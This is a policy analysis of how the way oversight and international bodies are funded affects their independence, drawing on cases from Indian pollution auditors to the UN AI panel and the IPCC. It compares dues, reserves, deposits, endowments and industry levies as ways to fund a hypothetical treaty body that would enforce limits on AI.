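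Fifteen of the 34 audit firms that took part in 2010 worked under both systems. These 15 reported more truthfully when the researchers assigned and paid them, so the result does not come from honest auditors choosing to join the trial.

### Separating who pays from who chooses

The trial cannot fully separate the effect of payment from the effect of choice, because the researchers changed both at once, along with the checking and the size of the fee. Only the accuracy bonus began at a different time. Accuracy improved after it started, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers did not assign it at random, and something else could have changed that year.

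The higher fee alone was probably not enough. Duflo and colleagues point out that an auditor could have taken the 45,000 rupees and still skipped the work. The remaining explanations are the plant's choice of auditor, its control over the payment and the chance of detection. The researchers connect these three in a simple model.

1. A plant that hires its own auditor can make the payment depend on the report.
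2. For a false report, it must compensate the auditor for the risk that the regulator finds out and strikes the auditor off.
3. It gets a discount, because a reputation for leniency brings the auditor other clients.
4. It buys the false report if that costs less than the fine and less than cleaning up.

Suppose the auditor's future business is worth 100,000 rupees, 10,000 of which comes from a reputation for leniency. The plant faces a fine of 20,000 rupees, and cleaning up would cost more than that. If the chance of detection is 20 per cent, a false report costs the auditor 20,000 rupees in expected business and gains it 10,000, so the plant can buy one for an extra 10,000, half the fine. Lying stops being profitable only when the chance of detection passes 30 per cent, because the extra payment would then have to exceed the fine. If the plant cannot vary the payment, the auditor weighs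 only the risk of losing the business against the gain in reputation, and a 10 per cent chance of detection is enough to keep it honest.

In this model it does not matter who pays the auditor. A plant that had to pay a fixed fee to an auditor the regulator picked at random would have no more influence over the auditor than a plant that paid nothing. Random assignment may also make a reputation for leniency less valuable, since it no longer attracts clients. The model leaves out bribes, which a plant can offer under any system, so audits still need to be checked.

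Gujarat adopted much of this package. According to 3ie (2019), a charity that helped fund the research, the state's January 2015 reform introduced random assignment of auditors, a fee set in advance and rechecks by academic experts. National rules issued in August 2025 also assign auditors at random (Vision IAS, *Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, 2025). *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, a legal commentary from Law and Other Things, argues that gaps in transparency and in the division of authority could still undermine the auditors' credibility.

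### A tax or a purchase

A fee works like a tax when the payer needs a decision from one particular body and owes the same amount whatever the decision is. The payer then can't use the fee to reward a favourable decision. The FDA's fee comes close to this, and so did the levy on Iraqi oil that paid for weapons inspectors. Payers as a group may still bargain over the rate and conditions, as drug companies do with the FDA every five years.

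When payers can choose between competing bodies, a body may win business by being lenient. Credit rating agencies, which assess the risk of bonds, usually take their fees from the bonds' issuers. According to IMF figures cited by Duflo and colleagues, 80 per cent of the complex mortgage-related securities that Standard & Poor's rated AAA between 2005 and 2007 had fallen below investment grade by mid-2009. In 2008 New York's attorney general got the agencies to agree to upfront payment for their ratings. That made it harder for an issuer to pay only for a good rating, but the issuer still chose the agency.

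Shipowners can choose the country that regulates a ship and, often, the private firm that inspects it. When the tanker *Erika* broke up off Brittany in December 1999, it flew Malta's flag and held a certificate from the Italian inspection firm RINA. In 2012 France's highest court upheld RINA's conviction for the pollution. The oil funds helped compensate the victims with money from importers, who were required to pay.

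Many fees fall between a tax and a purchase because payers can avoid them, but not always easily. An inventor can avoid WIPO by filing in each country separately, but this is slower to arrange and costs more once several countries are involved. A government with good credit can borrow from the markets instead of the IMF, but one in a crisis often cannot, so the Fund has the most power over the customers with the fewest alternatives. The same question of how easily payers can avoid a fee would apply to AI firms, which might be able to move their computing to another country.

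Even a levy that companies cannot avoid depends on their governments being in the treaty. The United States, one of the world's largest oil importers, never joined the current oil compensation funds. It pays for spills through a national fund, financed largely by its own tax on oil, so a refinery in Texas owes nothing to the international funds.

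## How are AI bodies funded, and how would proposed AI agencies be?

The UN's new AI bodies have no levy like the one on oil importers and no dues of their own. The first to start work was the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly created in August 2025. Its 40 members serve for three years, review research on the opportunities and risks of AI, and publish a yearly report. They are not allowed to prescribe policies or cover military AI. The panel has no power over anyone, but the developers of the products it judges, and their governments, are among those most able to pay for its work.

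### Three governments and a foundation

In the resolution that set up the panel, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the UN General Assembly asks the secretary-general to supply staff "within existing resources", so members' dues do not rise to pay for the panel. The Assembly also encourages governments, companies, foundations and other donors to give voluntarily and wants the gifts to be public. The resolution does not bar AI companies from giving, whereas the WHO bars private firms from paying for its standard-setting.

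When Guterres proposed the panel's members in February 2026, he had just warned that the UN could run out of cash by July, when the first report was due. At the *Secretary-General's Press Conference on the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence*, a reporter asked how a system with no money would support the panel. Guterres answered that there would be "a lot of possibilities of finding funding" because the purpose was of global interest. The UN's digital technology office, the ITU and UNESCO agreed to supply staff for the secretariat.

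The UN Scientific Panel on AI published its preliminary report on time. Its donors were the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, which is funded by eBay's founder. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* (2026), Tucker, Dignum and colleagues at Umeå University criticize the panel for naming these donors without disclosing the amounts, the conditions or how much of the support was in cash. Without those details, outsiders cannot tell whether the panel could do its work if one donor stopped paying. They stress that they have no evidence that donors have captured the panel. They want donors to pool their money so that no government's gift pays for a particular piece of work. Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, and the site that published the article has taken grants from the Omidyar Network.

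In September, Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties*, alleged that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it assessed. Such ties are a reason to read the panel's report more sceptically, but they do not prove that money changed it. In the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), the members warn that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI are lacking, an unfavourable finding for the companies. This warning does not prove the members' independence either, since some early investors in AI companies worried about the same dangers. Under the resolution, members must disclose their conflicts of interest when they are nominated and afterwards, but the UN does not have to publish the disclosures.

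The panel's leaders also have to ask the governments they advise for money. According to UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026), co-chair Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, told the General Assembly in June that an April meeting in Madrid had been crucial to finishing the report, and asked delegates to keep funding such meetings. The other co-chair, the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, had just told them that the panel felt the pull of governments and of "a heavily industry-funded field".

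The United States opposed the panel. In an Associated Press report carried by the Inquirer, an American official said, "We will not cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian governments may influence. The US government has no obvious way to withhold money from the panel alone, because other donors fund it and its staff come from three organisations. It can only reduce the resources that all UN bodies share, as it has already done. The Assembly may decide whether to keep the panel when it reviews its wider agreement on digital technology in the session that begins in September 2027.

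### The climate panel's letters to governments

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the model for many proposals of this kind, has worked since 1988 with very little money. Its 195 member governments pay voluntarily into a trust fund. In July 2025 its secretariat wrote to ask them for larger contributions, according to the IPCC (2026). It also reduced staff travel, scheduled meetings back to back, looked for outside money for its pavilions at climate conferences, and froze a vacant junior post.

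These savings are small, and the IPCC can manage with them because it does not pay for its largest input, the work of the scientists who write its reports. Universities, research institutes and governments pay their salaries. A government that stops its contribution can make meetings harder to hold, but it cannot easily stop the science. The sum is also small enough for others to replace. When the United States stopped paying in 2017, President Emmanuel Macron of France promised that Europe would make up the difference. In January 2026, the United States announced that it would leave 66 bodies, including the IPCC.

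Governments approve the summary of each IPCC report line by line, which gives them more direct influence over its conclusions than its trust fund does. Tucker and colleagues consider this approval a greater threat to the IPCC's independence than funding. The UN's AI panel publishes under its own authority, and its members say they had full discretion over the content.

An AI panel may be less able to rely on volunteers than the IPCC is. Justin Curl, then a law student at Harvard, points out in *A Financial Primer on a New International AI Organization* (2024) that the IPCC reports every five to seven years, while an AI panel would have to update its findings much more often. He expects such a panel to need a larger budget to pay its experts. Members of the UN panel attended two or three meetings a week in the spring of 2026, and the resolution makes no provision for paying them. Salaries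 would ease the strain, but they would also give donors more influence, because the panel would depend more on money that donors could withdraw.

### A global fund that donors would help to run

The UN has asked for far more money to spread AI than to study it. In *Call for a Global Fund on artificial intelligence*, Guterres set a target of $3 billion to build basic skills, data and computing power in developing countries. He said this was less than 1 per cent of a single technology company's annual revenue, which is true only of the largest companies.

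The United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025) sets out the plan behind the target. It proposes an initial commitment of $1 billion to $3 billion to help the least equipped countries over two to four years. Governments and philanthropies would supply most of the money voluntarily. Donors would sit on the steering committee with UN agencies, representatives of the countries that receive grants, and others. Independent technical panels would assess investments, and an advisory group would give small donors and civil society a say.

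The plan does not set the number of donor seats. Its wording would allow a committee like the Clean Technology Fund's, where recipients hold half the seats, or one closer to the council of FoodSystems 2030, where recipients are not entitled to any.

The plan also suggests that large technology platforms could donate between 0.01 and 0.05 per cent of the value of their transactions. At the higher rate, raising $3 billion would take $6 trillion in transactions, roughly a year of the world's online retail sales. At the lower rate it would take $30 trillion. The plan cites Unitaid, a health agency that has received more than $2.5 billion since 2006 from a charge on airline tickets. Airlines have to collect that charge because governments such as France's made it law, but the platforms could stop donating, so a fund that relied on them would have to keep them content.

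Another option would bind donors more tightly. Since 2006, Gavi, the vaccine alliance, has raised money through bonds backed by governments' legally binding pledges, which last 10 to 20 years. The bonds give Gavi the money at once, and they nearly doubled its funding in the first five years. Donors to a similar AI fund could still choose its purpose at the start, but they would have much less power to interrupt its work later. The UN proposes such bonds for data centres and training, which have large upfront costs. An inspectorate's costs are mostly salaries and recur every year, so borrowing against future pledges would help it less.

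### National institutes, and a headquarters in Shanghai

Among public bodies, national institutes do most of the practical testing of advanced AI, and each government funds its own. In 2024 Curl put the budget of Britain's AI Safety Institute at £100 million and that of the American one at $10 million. The British figure was the start-up funding the government had announced in 2023, not an annual budget. Canada promised its institute C$50 million over five years.

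A foreign government cannot interrupt this work by refusing to pay, but a national institute depends entirely on its own government. In 2025 the British and American governments dropped the word "safety" from their institutes' names and shifted their missions toward national security and, in the American case, toward helping industry compete. Each could do this without another government's consent. Curl notes that the institutes share information but have no formal procedures for coordinating their work. An international enforcer might borrow their specialists, as UNSCOM borrowed inspectors for Iraq, but it would then face the question of whom those specialists answer to.

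In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization outside the UN, and his government offered Shanghai as the headquarters. Host governments commonly provide a building, and some contribute much more. The United Arab Emirates won the headquarters of the International Renewable Energy Agency in 2009 after offering to pay much more than its share of the new agency's costs, and it has given extra money since.

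A host that pays most of an organisation's early bills has the most influence while the organisation is hiring its senior staff and writing its rules. Other members' dues may later reduce the host's share of the budget, but they do not undo those first choices. The founders could limit the host's influence by treating the building as a gift and paying the core staff from assessed contributions from the first year. If China, as host, also paid the staff, governments that doubted the organisation's findings about Chinese companies could cite that funding as a reason, whether or not Beijing had interfered.

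### What a new agency might cost

Many proposals for an AI agency do not say who would pay for it. In May 2023, for example, OpenAI's leaders called for an authority like the International Atomic Energy Agency that could inspect the most advanced AI projects, but did not discuss its budget. Curl tried to fill this gap by reviewing the budgets of 20 international organisations and sorting them by what they do. He also gave reasons why money alone might not make each kind of AI body work.

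| Task | Curl's estimate of the yearly cost | Other obstacles he sees |
|---|---|---|
| Building scientific agreement | $5 million to $50 million | Predictions about AI vary widely, and more money may not improve them |
| Coordinating policy | $50 million to $500 million | Governments resist giving up decisions |
| Enforcing standards | $50 million to $500 million | Countries that control the supply of AI chips have little reason to share that control |
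| Managing systemic risks and crises | $100 million to $1 billion | Different dangers need different specialists, some of whom work elsewhere |
| Joint research | $1 billion to $10 billion | Private companies can outspend governments on computing |
| Sharing benefits | $1 billion to $10 billion | Companies guard their models, and some regions lack reliable internet |

The highest figure in most rows is ten times the lowest, so the estimates are useful mainly for telling one kind of organisation from another. The range for enforcement may also be too low, since the IAEA's yearly revenue of €724 million is well above it, even if part of that pays for technical help. An AI enforcer's cost would depend on how many data centres it had to inspect and how often, which Curl does not try to estimate.

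Curl thinks political resistance is probably a larger barrier to an enforcement body than cost. He asks why a government that can write export controls with a few allies would defer to an international agency. This may explain why so many proposals include little about funding, since governments first have to be persuaded to want the agency. But a government deciding whether to accept inspectors would want to know how much of their pay would come from its rivals.

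### Curl's principles, applied to an enforcer

The first of Curl's five principles for funding an AI organisation is that the formula for dues should align members' interests with the organisation's. He likes formulas under which members that benefit more pay more, such as the IMO's, which uses shipping tonnage, and the World Trade Organization's, which uses trade. For a research body, he suggests basing dues on the number of researchers from each member. Italy would then pay more than Germany at CERN, the European physics laboratory, because Italians make up 16.1 per cent of its personnel and Germans 9.3 per cent.

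The nearest equivalent for an enforcer would be to charge members according to their AI computing power. In its preliminary report, the UN panel cites estimates that the United States has 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China has 15 per cent. On those figures, the United States would pay three quarters of the budget. Curl wants a ceiling on each member's share, but dues would then no longer match computing power. If neither country paid more than the UN's maximum of 22 per cent, the countries with the remaining 10 per cent of computing power would have to pay 56 per cent of the budget. Members could also lower their dues by hiding chips, which the enforcer would be trying to count.

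Curl's second principle is to be patient with members that cannot pay and penalize those that refuse. When Greece could not afford its CERN dues during its debt crisis, CERN suspended the dues and kept Greece as a member. The penalties Curl suggests include losing access to scientific reports, meetings, computing resources, emergency assistance and evaluations of AI models. Some of these would backfire if an AI enforcer used them. A government that did not want its companies' models evaluated would be glad to lose that service, and withholding help in an emergency could endanger countries that had paid.

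Curl's third principle is that an AI organisation should be able to carry out its core functions even if every donor withdrew its voluntary contributions. Curl supports this with the claim that the WHO hesitated over Covid-19 for fear of losing China's gifts, but those gifts were too small to explain much. The principle doesn't depend on that example, but as the OPCW's planned pause shows, a body could satisfy it completely and still stop work if its largest member withheld its dues.

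For the fourth, on earmarked gifts, Curl adopts Daugirdas's rules, which require a minimum number of donors, cap each donor's share and identify conditions an organisation should refuse. He would accept a gift reserved for vaccines, for example, but not one reserved for vaccines made in the donor's country.

The fifth is that the organisation should earn some of its own money. The International Organization for Standardization gets nearly a third of its revenue from royalties on the sale of its standards. An AI enforcer could charge for audits. Curl estimates that auditing the 45 or so companies that can build their own large models, at about $200,000 an audit, would raise $9 million a year, which he rounds to $10 million. He argues that the companies could easily afford it, because American listed companies spend an average of $2.2 million complying with financial reporting rules.

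The audit price is the weakest part of this estimate. It comes from the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, which was describing what AI audits can cost companies, not what it would cost to check compliance with a treaty. The number of payers is also uncertain. Curl counts companies with the resources to build large models, while the UN panel finds that only a handful of developers have trained frontier models. At $200,000 each, ten companies would bring in $2 million. Even the full $9 million is less than a fifth of what the cheapest enforcement body in Curl's table would cost.

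Curl's plan depends on member states passing laws that require leading companies to pay for audits by the agency. Those laws would make the fee closer to a tax than a purchase, since companies could not choose a more lenient auditor. But a treaty that stopped companies from training the most advanced models would remove the reason for many of the audits. The agency's fee income would then fall, as the OPCW's repayments did.

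### Two versions of one treaty

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California research group that expects superhuman AI to kill everyone unless governments halt its development, has published two versions of a draft treaty to halt it. One is on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The other is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025). Both would ban large training runs and monitor AI chips, but their articles on the governing body treat funding very differently.

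| | Version on the book's website | November 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays the regular budget | All parties | Members of the Executive Council, at first only the United States and China |
| How they divide it | A scale derived from the UN's, with a floor and a ceiling that the Executive Council sets | A scale that the Executive Council sets |
| Who adopts the budget | All parties, with one vote each | The Executive Council, by consensus |
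| Voluntary contributions | For AI safety research and capacity-building | Not mentioned |

The website version follows the UN and the OPCW in funding inspections from the regular budget and using voluntary money for work such as test facilities, sharing good practice, and research on how to make AI systems do what people intend. This would keep donors from paying inspectors' salaries, as the IAEA's policy does. But the article only lists the purposes governments may give money for and does not forbid other gifts, so an agency short of inspectors could argue that it was allowed to accept money to hire them.

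This version would also reproduce the UN's long dispute over budget votes, since on the UN's current scale the United States and China would together owe about 42 per cent of the budget but have two votes. The 15-member Executive Council recommends the budget and decides most questions by majority. The five permanent members of the Security Council have seats on the Executive Council but no veto.

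In the November version, the two governments that pay also control the money completely, so neither could complain that other countries were spending its contribution. But the council can't adopt a budget unless both agree, so either could stop the funding by refusing to approve next year's budget, without breaking any duty to pay. If the two split the cost equally, each would supply half the money, a far larger share than the 22 per cent that has been enough to disrupt the UN. Neither version's article includes a penalty for non-payment.

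Scher and colleagues chose this structure because they think no agreement would work without the United States and China. They also leave as much verification as possible to the two governments, which would continue to check on each other with their own satellites and intelligence agencies. The shared technical body would do only what has to be central, such as setting and clarifying the limits. If that body ran out of money, the two governments would still have some idea of what the other was doing. Smaller countries without these capabilities would lose most of their information about both, even though the treaty would still bind them.

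### Money and votes in a joint AGI project

In the November version, the governments on the council pay because they have power. Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, has looked at the opposite arrangement, in which investment brings power. It proposed the satellite organisation Intelsat as a model for an international project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can do. The project would develop AGI under shared control, so it would not be an enforcer.

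Eleven countries set up Intelsat in 1964 to build a worldwide satellite network. Members voted in proportion to their investment, and the American company Comsat began with 61 per cent of the investment and the votes. Other countries accepted American control because they wanted the satellites and could not easily build their own. Under the permanent agreements that took effect in 1973, each country invested in proportion to its use of the system, and no member could cast more than 40 per cent of the votes. The United States lost its majority but remained the largest investor.

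CERN's members, by contrast, pay in proportion to the size of their economies, but each has one vote. Curl prefers this arrangement for an AI organisation because it gives developing countries a fuller voice. For an AGI project, the choice would depend on what the founders most needed from other governments. Votes in proportion to money would help attract large investors, while equal votes would do more to reassure countries that feared the technology and could not afford to buy a share.

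Intelsat's members also had a commercial reason to keep paying, because the network earned a return on their investment. A government that withheld money from a successful AGI project would give up some of its claim to the products. An enforcer would offer no such return. Its benefit would be to keep other countries from building something dangerous, and a government would get much of that benefit even while behind on its payments. If the founders gave votes in proportion to money anyway, the countries with the largest AI industries would probably buy the most votes, and those countries would also have the most to inspect.

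## Which funding design would best protect a world AI enforcer?

A world AI enforcer would eventually rule against a government that funds it, and neither version of MIRI's draft treaty covers what happens if that government then refuses to pay. To compare funding designs that do cover this, suppose an agency inspects data centres, counts AI chips and decides whether members have broken the treaty. It costs $500 million a year, the top of Curl's range for an enforcement body. Under a scale like the UN's, the United States would owe 22 per cent ($110 million), China 20 per cent ($100 million), and the other members the remaining $290 million.

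Each design has to answer the same five questions:

- Who can interrupt the money?
- Who can direct it?
- What happens to the budget when the agency rules against its largest payer?
- What does the design give the agency and its payers a reason to do?
- Would states sign it?

The budget would be hardest to protect if the United States and China stopped paying at the same time. NDTV's *UN's Next Chief Faces Wars, Divisions, And An Empty Bank Account* (2026) reports that the two countries owed the UN about 88 per cent of the $6.34 billion outstanding at the end of April. They were behind for different reasons, and at an AI agency a ruling against one would often please the other. But a ruling that tightened training limits for everybody could anger both.

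### Dues, a reserve and a lower ceiling

If the United States and China both stopped paying for two years, the agency would lose $210 million a year, or $420 million in all. To keep working at full strength, it would need a reserve of that size, equal to ten months' spending. If members filled the reserve on the same scale as their dues, the United States and China would themselves supply $176 million of it. Building the reserve over ten years would add 8.4 per cent to every member's annual dues.

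A smaller reserve might be enough if it protected only the agency's core duties. Suppose inspections and rulings cost $375 million a year, and the remaining $125 million goes to training, conferences and help for poorer members. The other members' $290 million would leave a gap of $85 million a year, so a $170 million reserve would cover two years. The agency would have to decide before any crisis which work takes priority. Otherwise, a government that disliked inspections could argue for cutting them during the shortage.

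A two-year reserve may be too small. The United States stopped paying UNESCO in 2011 but didn't leave until 2018, and seven years without American dues would cost this agency $770 million. A reserve mainly gives the other members time to decide whether to pay more. If they permanently covered the dues of both large payers, their own dues would rise by 72 per cent.

A ceiling of 10 per cent on any member's share would make that much easier. The United States and China would each owe $50 million, and the two-year gap would fall to $200 million. If both stopped for good, the others would have to pay only 25 per cent more. But like Olof Palme's plan for the UN, the ceiling would raise the other members' dues from the start, in this case by 38 per cent. Australia's bill, for example, would rise from $10.2 million to $14.1 million.

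No single payer can direct how assessed dues are spent, but one government can block a budget that needs consensus. To prevent this, the treaty could keep last year's budget in force, adjusted for inflation, until members agree on a new one. A government that wanted to weaken the agency would then have to win a vote to cut its budget.

### Paying before the first ruling

The agency could also ask each member to deposit two years' dues on joining, and take any unpaid dues from that member's deposit. Unlike a common reserve, this would make the defaulting government bear the cost, so Japan and Australia would not have to cover missed US payments.

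Deposits would also end the problems late payment causes. The New Indian Express' *India voices concern over UN's liquidity situation in 2026* (2026) reports that only 55 of the UN's 193 members paid their regular-budget dues within the 30 days allowed, and 141 had paid by the end of September. An agency with deposits could operate much the same whether a member paid in January or December.

Deposits of two years' dues from every member would total $1 billion, which is more than the agency needs. A member that owes the minimum of $5,000 a year can't harm the agency by not paying. The treaty could require deposits only from members that owe more than, say, $10 million a year.

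The rules for leaving matter as much as the size of the deposit. If a departing government got its deposit back, it would have a financial reason to leave. The agency could instead use the deposit to cover that government's share of the budget for two years after the government gave notice. The WHO had no such protection when the United States left owing its dues for 2024 and 2025.

The United States would owe $330 million in the first year, including $110 million in dues and a $220 million deposit. Under a 10 per cent ceiling it would owe $150 million. The American government paid the UN $725 million on one day in September 2026, so the sum alone need not stop it from joining. Congress, which approves money year by year, would probably object more to giving up two years of leverage than to the amount. It would be most likely to agree when the treaty was new, because governments would want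 it in force and none would yet have a ruling to resent. Development banks also collect capital from their members at that stage.

An endowment would take the idea further. The agency would invest a large sum once and fund itself from the returns. At 4 per cent a year, it would need $12.5 billion to earn $500 million, so members would in effect pay 25 years' dues at the start. The American share would be $2.75 billion and the Chinese share $2.5 billion. Curl mentions that the US Federal Reserve funds itself entirely from interest on its assets, but a central bank creates the money it uses to buy them, while the AI agency would have to get that money from governments.

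The $12.5 billion is enough only if the agency earns 4 per cent after inflation. If inflation took two of the four points, the fund would have to be $25 billion to keep its buying power. The fund's income also would not grow with the agency's workload, so if the number of data centres doubled, the agency would have to ask governments for more money. A partial endowment of $5.25 billion would earn $210 million, enough to replace American and Chinese dues permanently.

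Once the fund was full, a ruling against the United States or China would not cost the agency any funding. But a government could still freeze the fund's assets. In 2022 Western governments froze roughly $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves, and American sanctions have made ordinary banking difficult for officials of the International Criminal Court. The agency would have to spread its assets over several countries and currencies. It would also have to avoid shares in AI companies, which a global index fund would hold in large amounts.

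States would probably refuse to fund a full endowment. They would have to give up the power to interrupt funding before they had seen how the agency behaved, and pay 25 times as much in the first year as they would in dues.

### Charging the industry

Companies could pay instead of governments. Curl's proposed audit fees would raise $9 million a year, or 1.8 per cent of this agency's budget. To fund the whole agency, each of the 45 firms in his proposal would have to pay about $11 million a year. A compulsory fee is a sound way to cover the cost of audits, as long as the agency assigns the auditors and charges the same whatever they find, but the proposed fees are too small to make the agency independent.

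A levy on AI investment could raise enough. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend roughly $725 billion on data centres and other capital goods in 2026, so a 0.1 per cent levy would raise about $725 million. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) put their combined plans at $720 billion to $740 billion at the end of October. Amazon alone planned to spend $220 billion, so it would owe $220 million, more than the United States and China together would owe in dues.

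All four companies are subject to American law. The US government can withhold 22 per cent of a budget funded by assessed dues, but Congress could stop this entire levy with a single act. Adding Chinese and other companies would help only a little, because the United States has three quarters of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers, according to estimates cited by the UN's AI panel.

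The levy's income would also rise and fall with the industry's spending. In January the four companies planned to spend a little over $640 billion. Those plans have since grown, which raised the levy's expected yield by about $90 million within the year. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) cites a Bank of America estimate that the biggest data-centre builders could spend up to $1,163 billion in 2027, about $163 billion more than they take in. Companies cannot spend more than they take in for long, so the levy's income could drop suddenly. If the four firms' spending fell by 31 per cent from its 2026 level, the levy would no longer cover the agency's budget.

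A treaty that worked could cause such a fall. If governments stopped companies from training more powerful models, companies would build fewer data centres and the agency would lose income. Its staff would have a reason to prefer a growing industry, much as the patent office in Geneva gains when people file more patent applications.

Members could weaken this incentive by fixing the budget first and using the levy only to divide it, as the IMO does with shipping tonnage. Raising $500 million from $725 billion of investment would require a rate of 0.069 per cent. If investment halved, the rate would double to 0.138 per cent and the agency's income would stay the same. This would work until there was hardly any investment left to charge.

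Capital spending also includes things that have little to do with AI, such as Amazon's warehouses, so a levy on AI chips would be easier to define. Few companies make the chips, and the enforcer would have to count them anyway. *Article III* of the draft treaty on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives the agency a division for tracking chips and checking the factories that make them. If makers sold $250 billion worth in a year, a levy of 0.2 per cent would pay for the agency and add $60 to the price of a $30,000 chip, which is too little to encourage much smuggling. But Curl notes that American, Japanese and Dutch companies dominate the supply chain, so a few governments could still interrupt the income.

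A levy might work best if it were temporary. Members could pay the budget through dues while the levy went into an endowment. At $725 million a year and a 4 per cent return, the endowment would reach $8.7 billion after ten years. It would then earn $348 million a year, about 70 per cent of the budget before inflation, and the agency would keep that income even if the industry shrank.

### "No global taxes"

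American governments have opposed this kind of levy for thirty years. In January 1996, during an earlier UN cash crisis, Secretary-General Boutros Boutros-Ghali suggested that members consider charges on currency trading, fossil fuels or international travel. He told the BBC that a tax would mean the UN was no longer "under the daily financial will of the Member States". The State Department rejected the idea within days. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Global Taxation and the United Nations* (2002), congressional auditors then found that the UN could tax people only if members amended its Charter. An amendment needs American ratification, which the US government said it would refuse.

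The same auditors reported that in early 1996, 77 countries joined the United States in saying they would consider only voluntary ways of funding the UN.

From the 1997 budget onwards, Congress allowed voluntary contributions to the UN only if the president certified that the organisation was not trying to tax Americans. The 1999 law that offered to pay off old American debts required a similar certificate, which covered fees as well as taxes. The United States then paid even though WIPO was charging American inventors for patent applications, so it evidently did not treat a fee for a service as a tax. It might therefore accept audit fees but oppose the levy. Twenty-two senators introduced the U.S. Senate's *Protection against United Nations Taxation Act of 2007* (2007), which would have withheld all American contributions until the president gave such a certificate.

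States could agree to a levy in an AI treaty without amending the UN Charter, as the members of the oil spill funds did in their own treaties. The obstacle is political, and the best current test of whether states can overcome it is the IMO's attempt to charge ships for their greenhouse gas emissions.

Under the IMO's proposed Net-Zero Framework, large ships would have to meet two fuel standards that rise every year. A ship that missed the higher standard would pay a fee on the shortfall into a fund run by the IMO, and one that also missed the lower standard would pay more. The fund would reward the cleanest ships and help poorer countries with their costs. The Maritime Executive's *Trump Takes Aim at IMO and the Net Zero Framework* puts the expected income at $10 billion to $15 billion a year.

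The shipping tax would cost the United States little. Zaritsky and Patrick (2026), in *Who Gets to Tax the Seas?*, cite an estimate of about $15 per American a year by 2030. They argue that the American government objects less to taxing shipping than to a tax that its own Treasury neither collects nor spends, although few American shipowners or fuel producers would gain from the scheme. In September 2026 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that "while I'm president, there will be no global taxes".

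American threats against governments and individual officials had already helped to delay the scheme in 2025. The Maritime Executive reported that two cabinet secretaries threatened sanctions on foreign officials who supported it. On 4 December 2026 governments postponed the decision again, until 2027. According to the World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026), most countries supported the core of the design, including the fund, but a handful prevented agreement.

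ABC News' *Countries again delay decision on global fee for shipping emissions* (2026) reports that Saudi Arabia wants shipowners to be able to invest directly in projects that cut emissions. AI companies might similarly propose to spend the money they would owe the enforcer on their own safety research. That could do some good, but the enforcer would receive none of the money.

An AI levy would be far smaller than the shipping charge. The imaginary agency would cost each American about 32 cents a year through ordinary dues. But if the objection is to who collects the money, a small levy is hardly more acceptable than a large one. Governments could meet that objection by collecting the levy themselves and passing it on. The US Treasury could then withhold the money, leaving the agency as exposed as it would be under dues, with a larger share of its budget coming from one country.

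### The designs compared

| Design | Who can interrupt it | Who can direct it | After a ruling against the largest payer | What it encourages | Would states sign? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dues, 22% ceiling | Any large payer | All members, through the budget | The agency may lose $110 million a year | Large payers use delay as leverage | Yes, many bodies already work this way |
| Dues, 10% ceiling | Any large payer, with less effect | All members, through the budget | The agency may lose $50 million a year | Large payers gain less by delaying | Perhaps, but most would pay more |
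| Two-year deposit | Nobody, for two years | All members, through the budget | No loss for two years | Both sides settle before the money runs out | Perhaps, when the treaty is new |
| Endowment | A government that can freeze the assets | Members, or a board they appoint | No loss | The agency protects its investments | Unlikely |
| Audit fees | The firms' governments | Members, who set the tariff | Little to lose | More audits than necessary | Probably |
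| Levy on AI investment | Mainly the United States | Members, through the budget | The agency may lose most of its income | The agency welcomes an AI boom | Probably not the United States |

The best combination that states might accept is dues with a 10 per cent ceiling, deposits from the large payers, and audit fees. Savings from the ceiling would offset the deposits. The United States would save $60 million a year compared with the UN's scale, so it would recover its $100 million deposit in less than two years. China would save $50 million a year and recover its deposit in two years.

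The agency could build up the rest of the protection without raising dues. At 4 per cent, the two deposits would earn $8 million a year. Adding the $9 million from audit fees would put $17 million a year into a common reserve, which would reach about $204 million after ten years with interest. If the United States and China then both stopped paying, the agency could run for four years without cuts, drawing on their deposits for two years and on the reserve for two more.

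Under this design, the other members would pay $110 million a year more in dues than on the UN's scale. If they refused, the agency could keep the 22 per cent ceiling and take deposits of $420 million from the two largest payers. It would be just as safe for two years, but after that it would lose more than twice as much each year.

### Rules to go with the money

The reserve should be at least as large as the arrears members can build up without being penalized. Under a rule like the UN's, which takes away a member's vote only at two years' arrears, the United States and China could stay just under $420 million behind indefinitely and keep their votes, which would use up the whole reserve. A one-year limit, as at the IMO, would reduce that maximum to just under $210 million, and a six-month limit would reduce it to just under $105 million.

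The penalty should also apply without a decision by other members. In 1964, governments had to decide whether to take away the Soviet Union's vote, and they backed down. In September 2026, the United States paid the UN just enough to keep its General Assembly vote, even though, according to NDTV, American officials had talked of putting the organisation on a "starvation diet". An automatic penalty seems to influence even a hostile payer, and a lower threshold for triggering it would probably bring in money sooner.

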